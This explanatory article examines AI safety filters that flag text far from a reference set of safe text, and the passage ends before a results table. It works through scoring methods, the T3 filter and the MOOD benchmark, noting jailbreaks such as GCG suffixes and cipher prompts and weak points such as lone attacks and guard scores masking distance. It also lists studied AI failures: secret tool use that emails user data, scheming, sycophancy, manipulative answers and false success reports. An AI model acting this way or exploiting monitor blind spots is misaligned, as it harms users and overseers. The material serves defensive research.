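# Treating distance from typical text as evidence that an AI system's output is unsafe

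## How a filter measures distance from typical text

Companies that run language models usually add safety filters, programs that check what users send or what the model writes back and decide whether to let it through. The usual kind is a guard model, a classifier that developers train on labelled safe and unsafe examples. It learns to recognize the harms in those examples, but Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* that new attacks and new kinds of harm keep appearing that the examples don't cover.

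A typicality filter is built without examples of harmful text. Its builders collect text they consider acceptable, called the reference set, and the filter flags any new text that is far from it, regardless of content. The technique comes from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which tries to recognise inputs from a different source or population than the reference set. Much of that work began with image classifiers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) gives the example of a network trained only on cats and dogs, which labels every picture "cat" or "dog" even when it shows something else.

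Suppose the owner of a home weather station pastes forty lines of its log into a chatbot and asks why the rainfall readings are ten times too high. The lines contain timestamps, sensor codes and a long web address. The request is harmless, but it doesn't look much like the questions about recipes, essays and holidays that make up most of this imagined filter's reference set.

Real reference sets are large and come mostly from public collections of chatbot requests. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used about 40,000 examples for its filter, T3, and Chen and colleagues used about 206,000 for each model they tested. Before any request arrives, a neural network called an encoder converts every text in the set into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Texts the encoder treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. One small, commonly used encoder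 produces 384 numbers per text, and larger ones produce 1,024 or more. Some filters use the language model's own internal activations instead of a separate encoder.

The same encoder turns the weather-station request into another point in that space. The filter scores how far the point lies from the reference set and compares the score with a threshold. The chatbot answers as usual unless the score exceeds the threshold, in which case the filter may block the exchange or report it to the developer for review. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes these two responses. A filter that checks the answer as the model writes it, as T3 can, may also stop generation partway.

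Some filters score only the user's prompt, some only the model's output, and some the whole conversation. This choice affects what a high score can reveal, because a model can refuse a harmful question or give a harmful answer to a harmless one.

### Four scores

The simplest score compares the new text with the centroid, the average of the embeddings in the reference set. Let z be the embedding of the new text, scaled to length 1, and let μ be the centroid. The cosine similarity between them is

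sim(z) = (z · μ) / ‖μ‖

A value of 1 means that z points in the same direction as the centroid, and 0 means that the two are at right angles. The filter flags low values. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines this rule because a recent detector of sleeper agents relies on it. Sleeper agents are models with hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. The filter has to store only one vector, but one vector is a poor summary of a varied collection. If half the reference set is about cooking and half is about Python code, the centroid falls between the two, where there may be no text.

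Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the averaging. The filter finds the reference texts closest to the new one and measures the distance to the k-th closest, written z₍ₖ₎:

rₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested this score on images, setting k to 50 for a dataset with ten classes and to 200 for one with a hundred. The choice of k affects the score of the weather-station owner's request. If k is 50 and the reference set holds sixty sensor logs, the request's fiftieth-nearest neighbour is one of those logs, and the score is low. If the set holds only ten logs, the fiftieth neighbour is a recipe or an essay question, and the score is high.

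Mahalanobis distance goes back to the centroid but rescales the distance by how much the reference set varies in each direction. With S as the covariance matrix of the reference embeddings, the table of how their coordinates vary together,

D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ) )

If a reference set has a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, a text 5 units from the centroid along the first axis has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5, while a text 5 units away along the second has a distance of 5. Only the second text is unusual for the set, but the Euclidean distance is the same for both. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) found that Mahalanobis distance was much better than Euclidean distance at spotting requests outside a dialogue system's domain. Mahalanobis distance treats the reference set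 as a single cloud with one centre, or as one cloud per class where labels exist. Sun and colleagues tested their image embeddings and found that they did not have the bell-curve shape this assumes.

Perplexity needs no embedding. It measures how surprising a language model finds a text, and higher means more surprising. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) w₁ to wₙ, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as

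PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. If each probability is one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1,000. The text the model learned from serves as an implicit reference set. Feng and colleagues make the reference set explicit by fine-tuning a model on safe conversations and then measuring how badly it predicts new ones.

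The weather log has high perplexity because the digits of a sensor reading are hard to predict. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an account of Google's defences against instructions hidden in the material its model reads, notes that code, web addresses and mathematics may also have high perplexity by nature, so a single threshold may not suit every topic. Averaging can also make a filter miss unusual text. Feng and colleagues found that when only a few tokens in a conversation are odd, the rest dilute the signal. A windowed filter addresses this by splitting the text into short chunks and flagging it if any chunk scores high. This makes the filter more sensitive to a short run of gibberish, but also more likely to flag harmless text that contains a long web address.

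### From a score to a decision

Diers and Pigorsch stress that the system must eventually make a yes-or-no decision, so the score needs a threshold. The usual method sets the threshold from the reference set alone, without using any unsafe text. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets out the steps for the nearest-neighbour score: compute the k-th neighbour distance of every reference text, sort the distances in ascending order, and choose an error rate α. With 40,000 reference texts and α at 1%, the threshold is the 39,600th distance, and the filter flags any text with a larger one. The 1% error rate therefore applies to text like the reference set, and it covers the weather-station owner only if that set includes logs.

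What a perplexity filter catches depends on its threshold. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested an early filter meant to catch the near-gibberish strings that an optimisation program appends to a harmful request to make a model comply. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in ordinary English. The filter was good at detecting strange strings and caught every prompt the optimiser had produced, but it let through every plain AdvBench request, since none could exceed the collection's own maximum.

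At a given threshold, a filter's recall is the share of unsafe texts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of safe texts it flags. Lowering the threshold can only raise these rates or leave them unchanged. Researchers use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe text gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, plain distance from the centroid reached an AUROC of 0.733 and Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944.

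A filter can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the thresholds people would use. Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.913 for Mahalanobis distance on activations from the model LLaMA3-8B, but recall was 41% at a false positive rate of 5%. A simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples had an AUROC only 0.06 higher, yet its recall at the same false positive rate was about 90%.

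FPR@95 is the false positive rate, the share of safe texts wrongly flagged, when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unsafe texts. Sun and colleagues use a nearly identical label for a different error. They follow the custom in image work and treat familiar inputs as the positive class, so their figure is the share of unfamiliar images that the system wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

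### The typical set

The word "typical" has a technical meaning in information theory that differs from closeness to an average. Take a coin that lands heads nine times in ten and toss it a thousand times. The single most probable sequence is a thousand heads, but nobody will ever see it. What people see is sequences with about 900 heads, each far less probable than the all-heads run but so numerous that together they take up nearly all the probability. Those sequences form the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, use the formal definition: for a distribution p with entropy H (its average surprise) and a small tolerance ε, the typical set contains the sequences x₁ to x_N for which

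H − ε ≤ −(1/N) log p(x₁, …, x_N) ≤ H + ε

The condition has two sides. A sequence can fail by being too surprising, and it can fail by being too predictable.

The same thing happens in embedding spaces. A standard Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions is a bell curve with variance 1 in every direction. The squared distance of a random point from the mean is a sum of 1,024 squares that average 1 each, so it is about 1,024, and the distance itself is about 32. About 99.5% of points lie between 30 and 34 from the mean. The density is highest at the mean, about 10²²² times higher than at a distance of 32, but there is so little volume near the mean that almost all points lie in a thin shell around it. Text embeddings can behave similarly. Ganguly and colleagues plotted 10,000 safe prompts in 1,024 dimensions and found that their distances from the mean closely followed the Gaussian pattern.

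So the centroid is itself untypical, and *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that a test could reasonably class it as an outlier. In the Gaussian case, a filter that measures distance from the centroid flags a point at distance 40 and passes one at distance 5, while a typicality test flags both. Using nearest-neighbour distance instead does not remove the discrepancy, at least on embeddings not rescaled to length 1. Two random points in this Gaussian lie about 45 apart, but the centroid lies 32 from nearly every point, so it would appear to have closer neighbours than any real member of the set.

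The difference has caused errors. Nalisnick and colleagues discuss an image model trained on photographs of frogs, horses, ships and trucks that assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images. A filter that flagged only low likelihood would have accepted the house numbers. A text filter that flags only high perplexity has the same gap for text that is too predictable, such as one common word repeated for a page. Most of the filters called typicality filters here use a one-sided test of this kind, so they never flag text for being too predictable.

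### What a flag is evidence of

Neither test measures harm. Statisticians have long defined an outlier as an observation so deviant that it raises suspicion of having been "generated by a different mechanism" (Hawkins, quoted by Diers and Pigorsch). A weather station produces text by a different mechanism from a person asking about dinner, but that doesn't make its text unsafe. Distance is evidence of harm only to the extent that P(far | unsafe), the probability that an unsafe text lies beyond the threshold, exceeds P(far | safe), the probability that a safe one does.

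Bayes' rule in odds form shows how much the premise buys:

P(unsafe | far) / P(safe | far) = [P(unsafe) / P(safe)] × [P(far | unsafe) / P(far | safe)]

The left side is the odds that a flagged text is unsafe. The first factor on the right is the odds that the text is unsafe before measuring its distance. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate. If this ratio is 1, a flag is not evidence either way about whether the text is safe. If it is below 1, a flag is mild evidence that the text is safe.

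A filter cannot determine the ratio from a reference set of safe text alone. Kadadekar proves a version of this for the centroid score. Suppose the safe centroid has length a, between 0 and 1, and the average unsafe embedding points in the same direction with length b. Safe texts then have an average similarity of a to the safe centroid, and unsafe texts an average of b. If b is smaller than a, unsafe texts are less similar to the centroid on average, as the filter's designer hoped, but if b is larger, they are more similar. Both cases fit the same safe data, so the centroid does not indicate which one holds. The second case is plausible because safe and unsafe answers to the same question share a topic, and the unsafe answers need only cluster more tightly around it.

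Kadadekar's proof concerns cosine similarity to a single centroid, and Kadadekar does not extend the proof to scores that model the spread of the safe data. Chen and colleagues defend such scores, but they also distinguish between learning the shape of safe text and using that shape to separate safe text from unsafe text. How well a detector learns the shape depends on the safe data, while whether the shape separates the two also depends on where the unsafe text lies.

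Even with a good likelihood ratio, most of a filter's flags can be wrong. Suppose a service handles a million messages, of which 0.1% are unsafe, and its filter has a recall of 45% and a false positive rate of 1%. The 0.1% is assumed, but the recall is close to the best average that Feng and colleagues reached at that false positive rate with one mid-sized model, by combining distance with a guard model.

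| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,440 | 989,560 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,440 flags, 450 are correct, or about 4%. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by the likelihood ratio, 45, but those odds start at only 1 to 999. A reviewer would read about 23 flagged messages for each unsafe one, and the weather-station owner's message would be among the 22 safe ones. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.045%.

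The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how much of the traffic is unsafe. On a service where 10% of messages were unsafe, about 83% of the same filter's flags would be correct. The share also depends on whether the 1% false positive rate holds outside the reference set. Suppose one safe message in twenty is about a subject missing from the reference set, and the filter flags half of those. The overall false positive rate then rises to about 3.5% and the likelihood ratio falls from 45 to 13. With the original traffic, little more than 1% of flags would be correct.

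How much weight distance deserves therefore depends partly on data, and researchers have taken three positions. Ganguly and colleagues hold that closeness to known safe text is the right test of safety, because nobody can list every harm in advance. The second position, which the experiments of Feng and colleagues support, is that distance is useful only alongside a trained classifier, where it can catch some of the failures that the classifier's examples did not cover. The third, which draws on Kadadekar's argument, is that text is not unsafe just because it is unusual, and that a filter needs some information about harmful text before its distances can count as evidence of harm.

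## The case for defining safety as closeness to known safe text

Developers of guard models are always catching up with attackers, who keep finding wordings that the training examples missed. Ganguly and colleagues argue that this contest favours attackers because they need only one gap, while defenders have to close them all. They propose describing acceptable use instead of listing harms, so that anything that departs from the description is suspect, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Their conference poster words the test as "Does this still look like typical safe usage?" They add that developers need to describe safe usage only once and can then reuse the description for new harms, subjects, languages and products.

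The argument holds only if legitimate requests, though varied, fill a fairly small region of embedding space and attacks fall outside it. Ganguly and colleagues expect attacks to fall outside because a prompt has to depart from ordinary language to exploit a weakness in the model. This reasoning fits the near-gibberish strings that an optimiser appends to a harmful request better than it fits a plainly worded request for a bomb recipe, since the sender of the latter may exploit no weakness and just hope that the model answers.

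### Allow-lists and one-class classification

Computer security had the same argument two decades earlier. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Marcus Ranum (2005) attacked the practice of letting every program run unless it appears on a list of known threats. An antivirus package of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate applications on his machine. He thought it absurd to track the viruses when a short list of permitted programs, which security engineers call an allow-list, would do. He persuaded the owners of a bank's website to accept only requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed addresses and to divert the rest to an isolated server.

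The comparison only partly supports T3, the filter that Ganguly and colleagues built. A computer can check exactly whether a program is one of the 30. Nobody can list every acceptable sentence, so T3 has to accept text that resembles its examples, and an attacker can try to make unsafe text resemble them too.

Another of Ranum's examples is closer to what a typicality filter does. In 1994 he wrote software that removed the entries he knew to be uninteresting from a firewall's logs and kept the rest. He didn't assume that the remaining entries were attacks, but some revealed faults he would never have thought to look for. If a person reviewed flagged messages this way, the weather-station owner's log would take a few seconds to check, whereas if the filter blocked them, the owner would get no answer.

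The statistical version of the idea is one-class classification. An ordinary classifier learns a boundary between two labelled groups. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) extended a standard method of this kind, the support vector machine (SVM), to unlabelled data. Their one-class SVM takes a single group of examples and draws a boundary around most of it. A setting called ν caps the share of training examples that fall outside the boundary, so with ν at 0.05 and 40,000 safe texts, at most 2,000 fall outside. T3 replaces each text with twelve numbers that describe the text's neighbourhood and, as its last step, applies a one-class SVM to those numbers.

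### How T3 scores a text

*Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) developed the method for images, and T3 adapts it to text. T3's main text describes a reference set of about 40,000 prompts, drawn equally from three public collections of instructions and answers (Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant), and states that the set contains nothing harmful. But the appendix lists a fourth source for the toxicity and attack tests, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, and the paper notes elsewhere that even the preferred answers in that collection contain a lot of profanity. The reference set may therefore have been less clean than the argument requires.

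Three encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) then convert every text into an embedding of length 1. Ganguly and colleagues use three because a text may have a typical embedding under one encoder but an unusual one under another.

For each encoder, T3 computes four measures from nearest neighbours. Let x₁ to x_m be the embeddings of the reference texts and y₁ to y_n the embeddings of the texts under test. Let a(xᵢ) be the distance from xᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference embeddings. This is the radius of a ball around xᵢ, which is small where reference texts are close together and large where they are sparse. Let b(yⱼ) be the corresponding radius around yⱼ, measured to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other test embeddings.

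*Precision* is 1 if the new text lies inside the ball of at least one reference text:

precision(yⱼ) = 1 if ‖yⱼ − xᵢ‖ < a(xᵢ) for some i, and 0 otherwise

*Density* counts how many of those balls contain it. The bracket below equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 when it doesn't:

density(yⱼ) = (1/km) Σᵢ [ ‖yⱼ − xᵢ‖ < a(xᵢ) ]

*Per-point recall* uses the new text's own ball and gives the share of reference texts inside it. Despite its name, it is unrelated to a filter's recall:

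per-point recall(yⱼ) = (1/m) Σᵢ [ ‖yⱼ − xᵢ‖ < b(yⱼ) ]

*Coverage* is 1 if the new text's ball contains any reference text at all:

coverage(yⱼ) = 1 if ‖yⱼ − xᵢ‖ < b(yⱼ) for some i, and 0 otherwise

Precision is 1 exactly when density is above zero, and coverage is 1 exactly when per-point recall is above zero. The four measures are therefore two counts, density and per-point recall, and two indicators of whether those counts are above zero.

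T3 computes four measures with each of three encoders, giving twelve numbers per text. To learn which values are normal, it splits the safe texts into two halves and scores one against the other. It then fits a model to the results, either a one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture, which describes data as a sum of up to 64 bell-shaped clusters. A new text gets a high risk score if its twelve numbers are rare among safe texts. Numbers can be rare because they are too high or too low, so T3, unlike most filters of this kind, can flag a text in an unusually crowded spot.

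### A worked example

In a simple example, k is 1 and four reference texts lie in a plane, with A at (0, 0), B at (2, 0), C at (0, 2) and D at (6, 0). A, B and C are each 2 units from their nearest neighbour, so each has a ball of radius 2. D's nearest neighbour is B, 4 units away, so its ball has radius 4.

Two new texts arrive together, P at (1, 1) and Q at (6, 6). P is inside the balls around A, B and C, each 1.41 units away, and outside the ball around D, which is 5.1 units away. Its precision is therefore 1 and its density is 3/4. Q is 6 units from D and further from the others, which puts it outside all four balls, so its precision and density are both 0.

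For the other two measures, P and Q are each other's nearest neighbour, at a distance of 7.07. A ball of that radius around P contains all four reference texts, and one around Q contains only D. If a third text, R, is added at (6, 7), one unit from Q, then Q's ball shrinks to radius 1 and contains none of the reference texts.

| Text | Tested with | Precision | Density | Per-point recall | Coverage |
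|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | P | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Q | P and R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Q now looks more suspicious because a similar text arrived with it, even though neither Q nor the reference set has changed. In *Forte*, Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that per-point recall and coverage make the method a comparison of two samples. They consider this harmless in practice because a system normally receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

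This matters more for a safety filter. Most of T3's accuracy comes from per-point recall and coverage. When Ganguly and colleagues used only precision and density, the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR@95) was between 21% and 35% on four benchmarks. It fell below 4% with only per-point recall and coverage, and below 2% with all four measures. A benchmark supplies hundreds of similar harmful texts at once, so each one has similar texts near it. A new attack that arrives alone among ordinary messages has none, like Q before R was added.

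The example also shows that T3 measures closeness locally. A text at (6, 3) has a precision of 1 although it lies 3 units from its nearest reference text, because D is isolated and has a wide ball, but a text at (−2, −1) has a precision of 0 although it lies only 2.24 units from A. If D were the only sensor log in the reference set, it would give a precision of 1 to a wide range of other logs, and to anything else that landed near them.

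### What the theorem proves

Ganguly and colleagues derive the expected values of the measures when the test texts come from the same source as the reference set. With m reference texts and n test texts, the expected per-point recall is k/n, the expected density is 1/m and the expected coverage is at most 1 − (1 − k/n)^m. They also state that expected precision approaches 1 as the reference set grows.

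The proof for per-point recall uses the distances from one text under test to the other n − 1 texts under test and to one reference text. If all the texts are independent draws from one distribution and no two distances tie, the reference text is equally likely to hold any of the n ranks from nearest to furthest. It is therefore among the k nearest with probability k/n. Duplicated prompts would violate these assumptions, so the proof would not hold for them.

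T3 learns its normal values from halves of about 20,000 texts each. With k at 5, that formula gives an expected per-point recall of 5/20,000, or 0.00025. In a batch of 32 live requests, it would be 5/32, or about 0.16, which is 625 times higher. Ordinary traffic would therefore look abnormal unless the operator compared each request with a stored pool of about 20,000 texts.

The statement about precision is wrong for a fixed k. The proof relies on the reference balls getting ever closer to every point where safe text can occur, but they can get close and still leave gaps. For example, if k is 1 and the reference points are scattered at random along a line, a new point from the same source that is away from the ends lands between two of them. It falls outside the left-hand ball whenever the left-hand point has a neighbour on its other side that is closer than the new point, which happens half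 the time. The same holds on the right, so the new point falls outside both balls a quarter of the time, and expected precision stays at 3/4 however many reference points there are. The mistake hardly affects the filter, because T3 learns its normal values from data rather than taking them from the theorem.

The next step is to show that the measures change when the tested texts come from a different distribution. Average precision falls if some harmful texts lie where safe text never occurs, and this still holds after the correction above. Average coverage falls even if the two groups overlap completely, provided that some regions hold relatively more harmful text than others. These results justify using the measures to tell two large populations apart, but they concern averages, so an individual harmful text can still score as typical. The proofs also don't depend on the second population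 being harmful, and would apply equally to harmless text with a different distribution, such as weather-station logs.

Ganguly and colleagues assume, in their results on precision, that the density of safe text stays above some minimum wherever safe text occurs. Real requests are unlikely to satisfy this assumption, because many legitimate subjects come up only rarely.

### Toxicity and hate speech

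Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on six collections of toxic or hateful text. With the one-class SVM, its AUROC was between 0.963 and 0.994. They say T3 gives up to 40 times fewer false positives than guard models. The closest figure in their toxicity results is 37 times, on OffensEval, where the guard model DuoGuard had an FPR@95 of 75.2% and T3 had 2.0%. On the Davidson collection, DuoGuard had 61.7% and T3 had 3.5%, a reduction of about 18 times.

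DuoGuard was a weak competitor by this measure. PolyGuard, another guard model, had a lower false positive rate on all six collections, and Perspective API, a commercial service that scores toxicity, had a lower rate than PolyGuard on five of them. The table gives each FPR@95, and the last column shows the best competitor's rate divided by T3's.

| Collection | T3 | DuoGuard | Best competitor | Ratio |
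|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 67.4% | 14.1% (Perspective) | 0.8 |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 61.7% | 10.7% (Perspective) | 3.0 |
| HASOC | 18.6% | 82.3% | 40.6% (Perspective) | 2.2 |
| HatEval | 4.1% | 81.2% | 25.9% (PolyGuard) | 6.4 |
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 75.2% | 51.7% (Perspective) | 26 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7% | 91.1% | 51.1% (Perspective) | 3.1 |

T3 still has the lowest rate on five of the six, usually by a factor of two to six, which is a real achievement for a method trained without any toxic examples. Perspective API has the lowest rate on Civil Comments.

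A more serious doubt is that T3 may have detected the type of text rather than harm. The harmful texts came from each collection, but the safe texts always came from a held-out part of the reference mixture. HatEval consists of tweets, and the reference mixture consists of instructions to chatbots. A filter that could only tell tweets from instructions would do well on this test, but it would also flag polite tweets. The test contained no polite tweets, so it can't rule this out.

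Simpler distances did much worse on the same texts. Mahalanobis distance, which had done well in the paper's opening illustration, reached an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.73 on these six collections, and nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.77 to 0.84. The four neighbourhood measures therefore improve on distance alone. They also seem sensitive to the encoder. Ganguly and colleagues advertise that users can plug better encoders into T3 over time, but with an eight-billion-parameter encoder, its FPR@95 on OffensEval was 39.8% instead of 2.0%.

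### Attacks and specialised subjects

AdvBench's plainly worded requests got past Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter. On the same benchmark, Ganguly and colleagues measured an FPR@95 of 15.8% for T3 with the Gaussian mixture, against 66.5% for PolyGuard. Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance did worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.27 and 0.42. By those two scores, AdvBench's requests look more typical than the held-out safe texts.

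If the requests aren't far away, T3 must be detecting something else, probably that AdvBench's requests closely resemble one another. Each has near neighbours within the benchmark, so its ball is small and contains few or no reference texts, as happened to Q when R was added. If so, the result depends on testing the requests together, and a single request in ordinary traffic could be harder to detect.

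T3's results on other attacks were weaker. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, its best rate was 58.5%, compared with 36% for Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 when Ganguly and colleagues used that model's confidence instead of its yes-or-no verdict. On BeaverTails and XSTest, T3 flagged more than three quarters of safe texts at the same setting.

On WildGuardMix, a mixed collection with human labels, T3's rate was 36.6%, the lowest of any method tested. A prompt counted as harmful here if it was labelled harmful or written in the style of an attack. Flagging a harmless request phrased like an attack therefore counted as a success, which builds part of the conclusion into the test.

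Ganguly and colleagues used a filter fitted to general prompts to score prompts that break the rules of specialised fields. The filter's FPR@95 was 0.9% for computer code and 0.4% for human resources, while every guard model they tested had 60% or more on both. The filter's rate was about 2% to 3% for education and cybersecurity and 12% for social media.

They conclude that harmful content leaves the same geometric trace in every field. But the safe texts were again general prompts, so the test did not measure whether T3 can tell a harmful HR request from an ordinary one. A filter that flagged everything about HR would have done just as well. Results from CIDER, an older nearest-neighbour method, give some support to this reading. Its false positive rate was between 87% and 98% on the six toxicity collections but only 36% on code, where the subject alone separates much of the harmful text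 from the safe text.

An operator may want to detect unfamiliar subjects. When Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the reference set and philosophy, literature and cooking as the unfamiliar text, nearly every method told the two apart almost perfectly. A tutor that should discuss only mathematics has a short list of acceptable uses, like Ranum's list of 30 programs, but a general chatbot does not.

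Developers may also need to learn safe usage more than once, although the poster suggests that once is enough. T3 needs little data, reaching an AUROC of about 0.90 with 1,000 safe examples. But Ganguly and colleagues fitted it to different reference sets for different tests: the general mixture for toxicity, attacks and specialised subjects, 30,000 OpenAssistant prompts for other languages, and 3,500 of a benchmark's own safe prompts for measuring needless refusals. An operator can refit the filter easily, but someone still has to notice that it needs refitting.

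### Running cost

Checking an answer while the model is still writing it adds little time. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and had it check the text every 20 tokens in batches of 32 requests. The checks run when the graphics processor would otherwise be idle.

Generating answers to 500 prompts took 6.34 seconds without T3 and 6.44 with it, an increase of 1.5%. For 5,000 prompts, the time rose from 38.0 to 40.3 seconds, or 6%. The test used a very small language model, with 125 million parameters, because fast generation makes it harder for the filter to keep up. The reference set was also small, with 1,000 examples. T3 compares each new text with every reference text, so using the full 40,000 would require more work per check. These runs measured speed, not whether T3 stopped the right answers.

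T3 took between 60 and 156 milliseconds per batch to check finished answers. DuoGuard was faster, at 41 to 108 milliseconds, while PolyGuard took at least 256 and Llama Guard at least 677. Running time is therefore no obstacle to using T3, even alongside a guard model.

When Ganguly and colleagues used T3 to separate preferred from rejected answers in hh-rlhf, which often differ by a single word, it did no better than guessing. They conclude that distance works only where safe and harmful text occupy separate regions. For borderline cases, they suggest using T3 as a quick first screen and then passing the text to a method that can reason about context and intent.

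## The case for using distance beside a trained classifier

Feng and colleagues start with a guard model and add a distance score to it, the reverse of the order Ganguly and colleagues suggest. In their account, the guard model tests whether a conversation is safe, and the distance score tests whether it is familiar. They want a monitor to flag any conversation that fails either test.

Feng and colleagues make a weaker claim for distance than Ganguly and colleagues do. They treat a large distance as a sign that the guard model's verdict may be unreliable, because the conversation is unlike the examples the guard was trained on. The conversation may still be harmless, but they accept some extra false alarms in order to catch failures that nobody had labelled.

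### How trained classifiers go out of date

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a classifier becomes less accurate. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated between February and December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month of data and did not retrain it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

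Most of these attacks were simulated. Piet and colleagues produced 3,000 of them by sampling from 76 jailbreak templates according to their popularity on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so a determined attacker might make it fail faster.

Piet and colleagues addressed this by retraining the detector every week on its own predictions. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one. This complicates the case for distance, because retraining solved the problem without it. But retraining worked only because the attacks changed slowly. Piet and colleagues also tested attacks generated automatically by two programs, AutoDAN and GCG, neither of which was represented in the training data. The retrained detector caught 10% of the AutoDAN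 attacks and 14% of the GCG attacks that produced harmful answers.

A second detector did much better, catching 51% and 79%. It separates the suspicious wording from the harmful request, attaches that wording to ten other harmful requests, and counts the kinds of harmful answer that result. This supports running a differently built detector beside the classifier, although this detector tests what a prompt does rather than measuring distance. Distance might have helped with GCG, which appends the kind of near-gibberish that Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter caught.

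Published guard models are also less accurate on new wordings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B, the guard model with the best score on public benchmarks, fell from 91.0% accuracy on those benchmarks to 33.8% on newly written prompts. The new set had only 145 prompts, and the drop varied widely between models. One of IBM's Granite guard models lost 6.5 percentage points.

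### How MOOD tests for unforeseen failures

Published guard models are hard to test on a new kind of harm, because their developers may already have trained them on something similar. Even a new failure would soon enter the training data of the next generation of models. Feng and colleagues avoided both problems by training their own guard models on a narrow set of examples and testing them on known failures left out of that set. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

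The guard models learned from 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts came from hh-rlhf, a language model wrote answers with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful each answer was. The test then used seven kinds of failure:

- **Jailbreaks**, such as a question about sabotaging an aircraft's navigation system written in a simple cipher.
- **Missing tools**, where the assistant invents a software tool or says that a failed action succeeded.
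- **Hidden tool use**, where the assistant secretly does something the user did not request. In one example, a user asks whether 17 is prime and the assistant sends an email with the user's data attached.
- **Insecure code**, where the assistant writes a program with security holes.
- **Scheming**, where the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful aim and a plan to hide it.
- **Extreme sycophancy**, where the assistant flatters the user lavishly, even about something dangerous.
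- **Controlling** answers, which subtly steer users towards actions that harm them.

In the last three groups, only the answers are unusual. The prompts resemble those in the training set, so a filter that scored only prompts would have nothing to detect.

Feng and colleagues used a language model to check that the held-out types of failure were absent from the guard model's training data. For most types, it flagged fewer than 1% of the training conversations as matches, but for controlling answers it flagged 7.8%. Feng and colleagues attribute most matches to mistakes by the checking model. But the guard model caught far more of the controlling answers than of any other held-out type, so controlling answers may have been more familiar to it than intended.

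### Combining the two scores

The monitor adds a weighted distance score to the guard model's score:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

Here x is a conversation, and λ sets how much distance counts. The weight is necessary because Mahalanobis distances typically ran from 50 to 100, while the guard's scores were much smaller. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar harms at a false positive rate of 1%. They did not use any of the seven held-out failures to choose it, since that would have given the monitor information about harms that were supposed to be new to it.

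The flagging threshold was the score that 1% of familiar safe conversations exceeded. The test set contained 2,160 of these conversations, so the threshold depends on the roughly 22 with the highest scores.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. A conversation with a guard score of −3 and a distance of 60 has a total of 3 and passes. With the same guard score and a distance of 90, the total is 6 and the monitor flags it. But a conversation with a guard score of −6 passes even at a distance of 100, because the total is only 4. The formula therefore differs slightly from the rule that Feng and colleagues describe, in which either answer is enough for a flag. If the guard model mistakenly gives an unsafe conversation a very low score, that score can cancel out a large distance.

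### What distance added

The table gives recall at the 1% threshold for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google.

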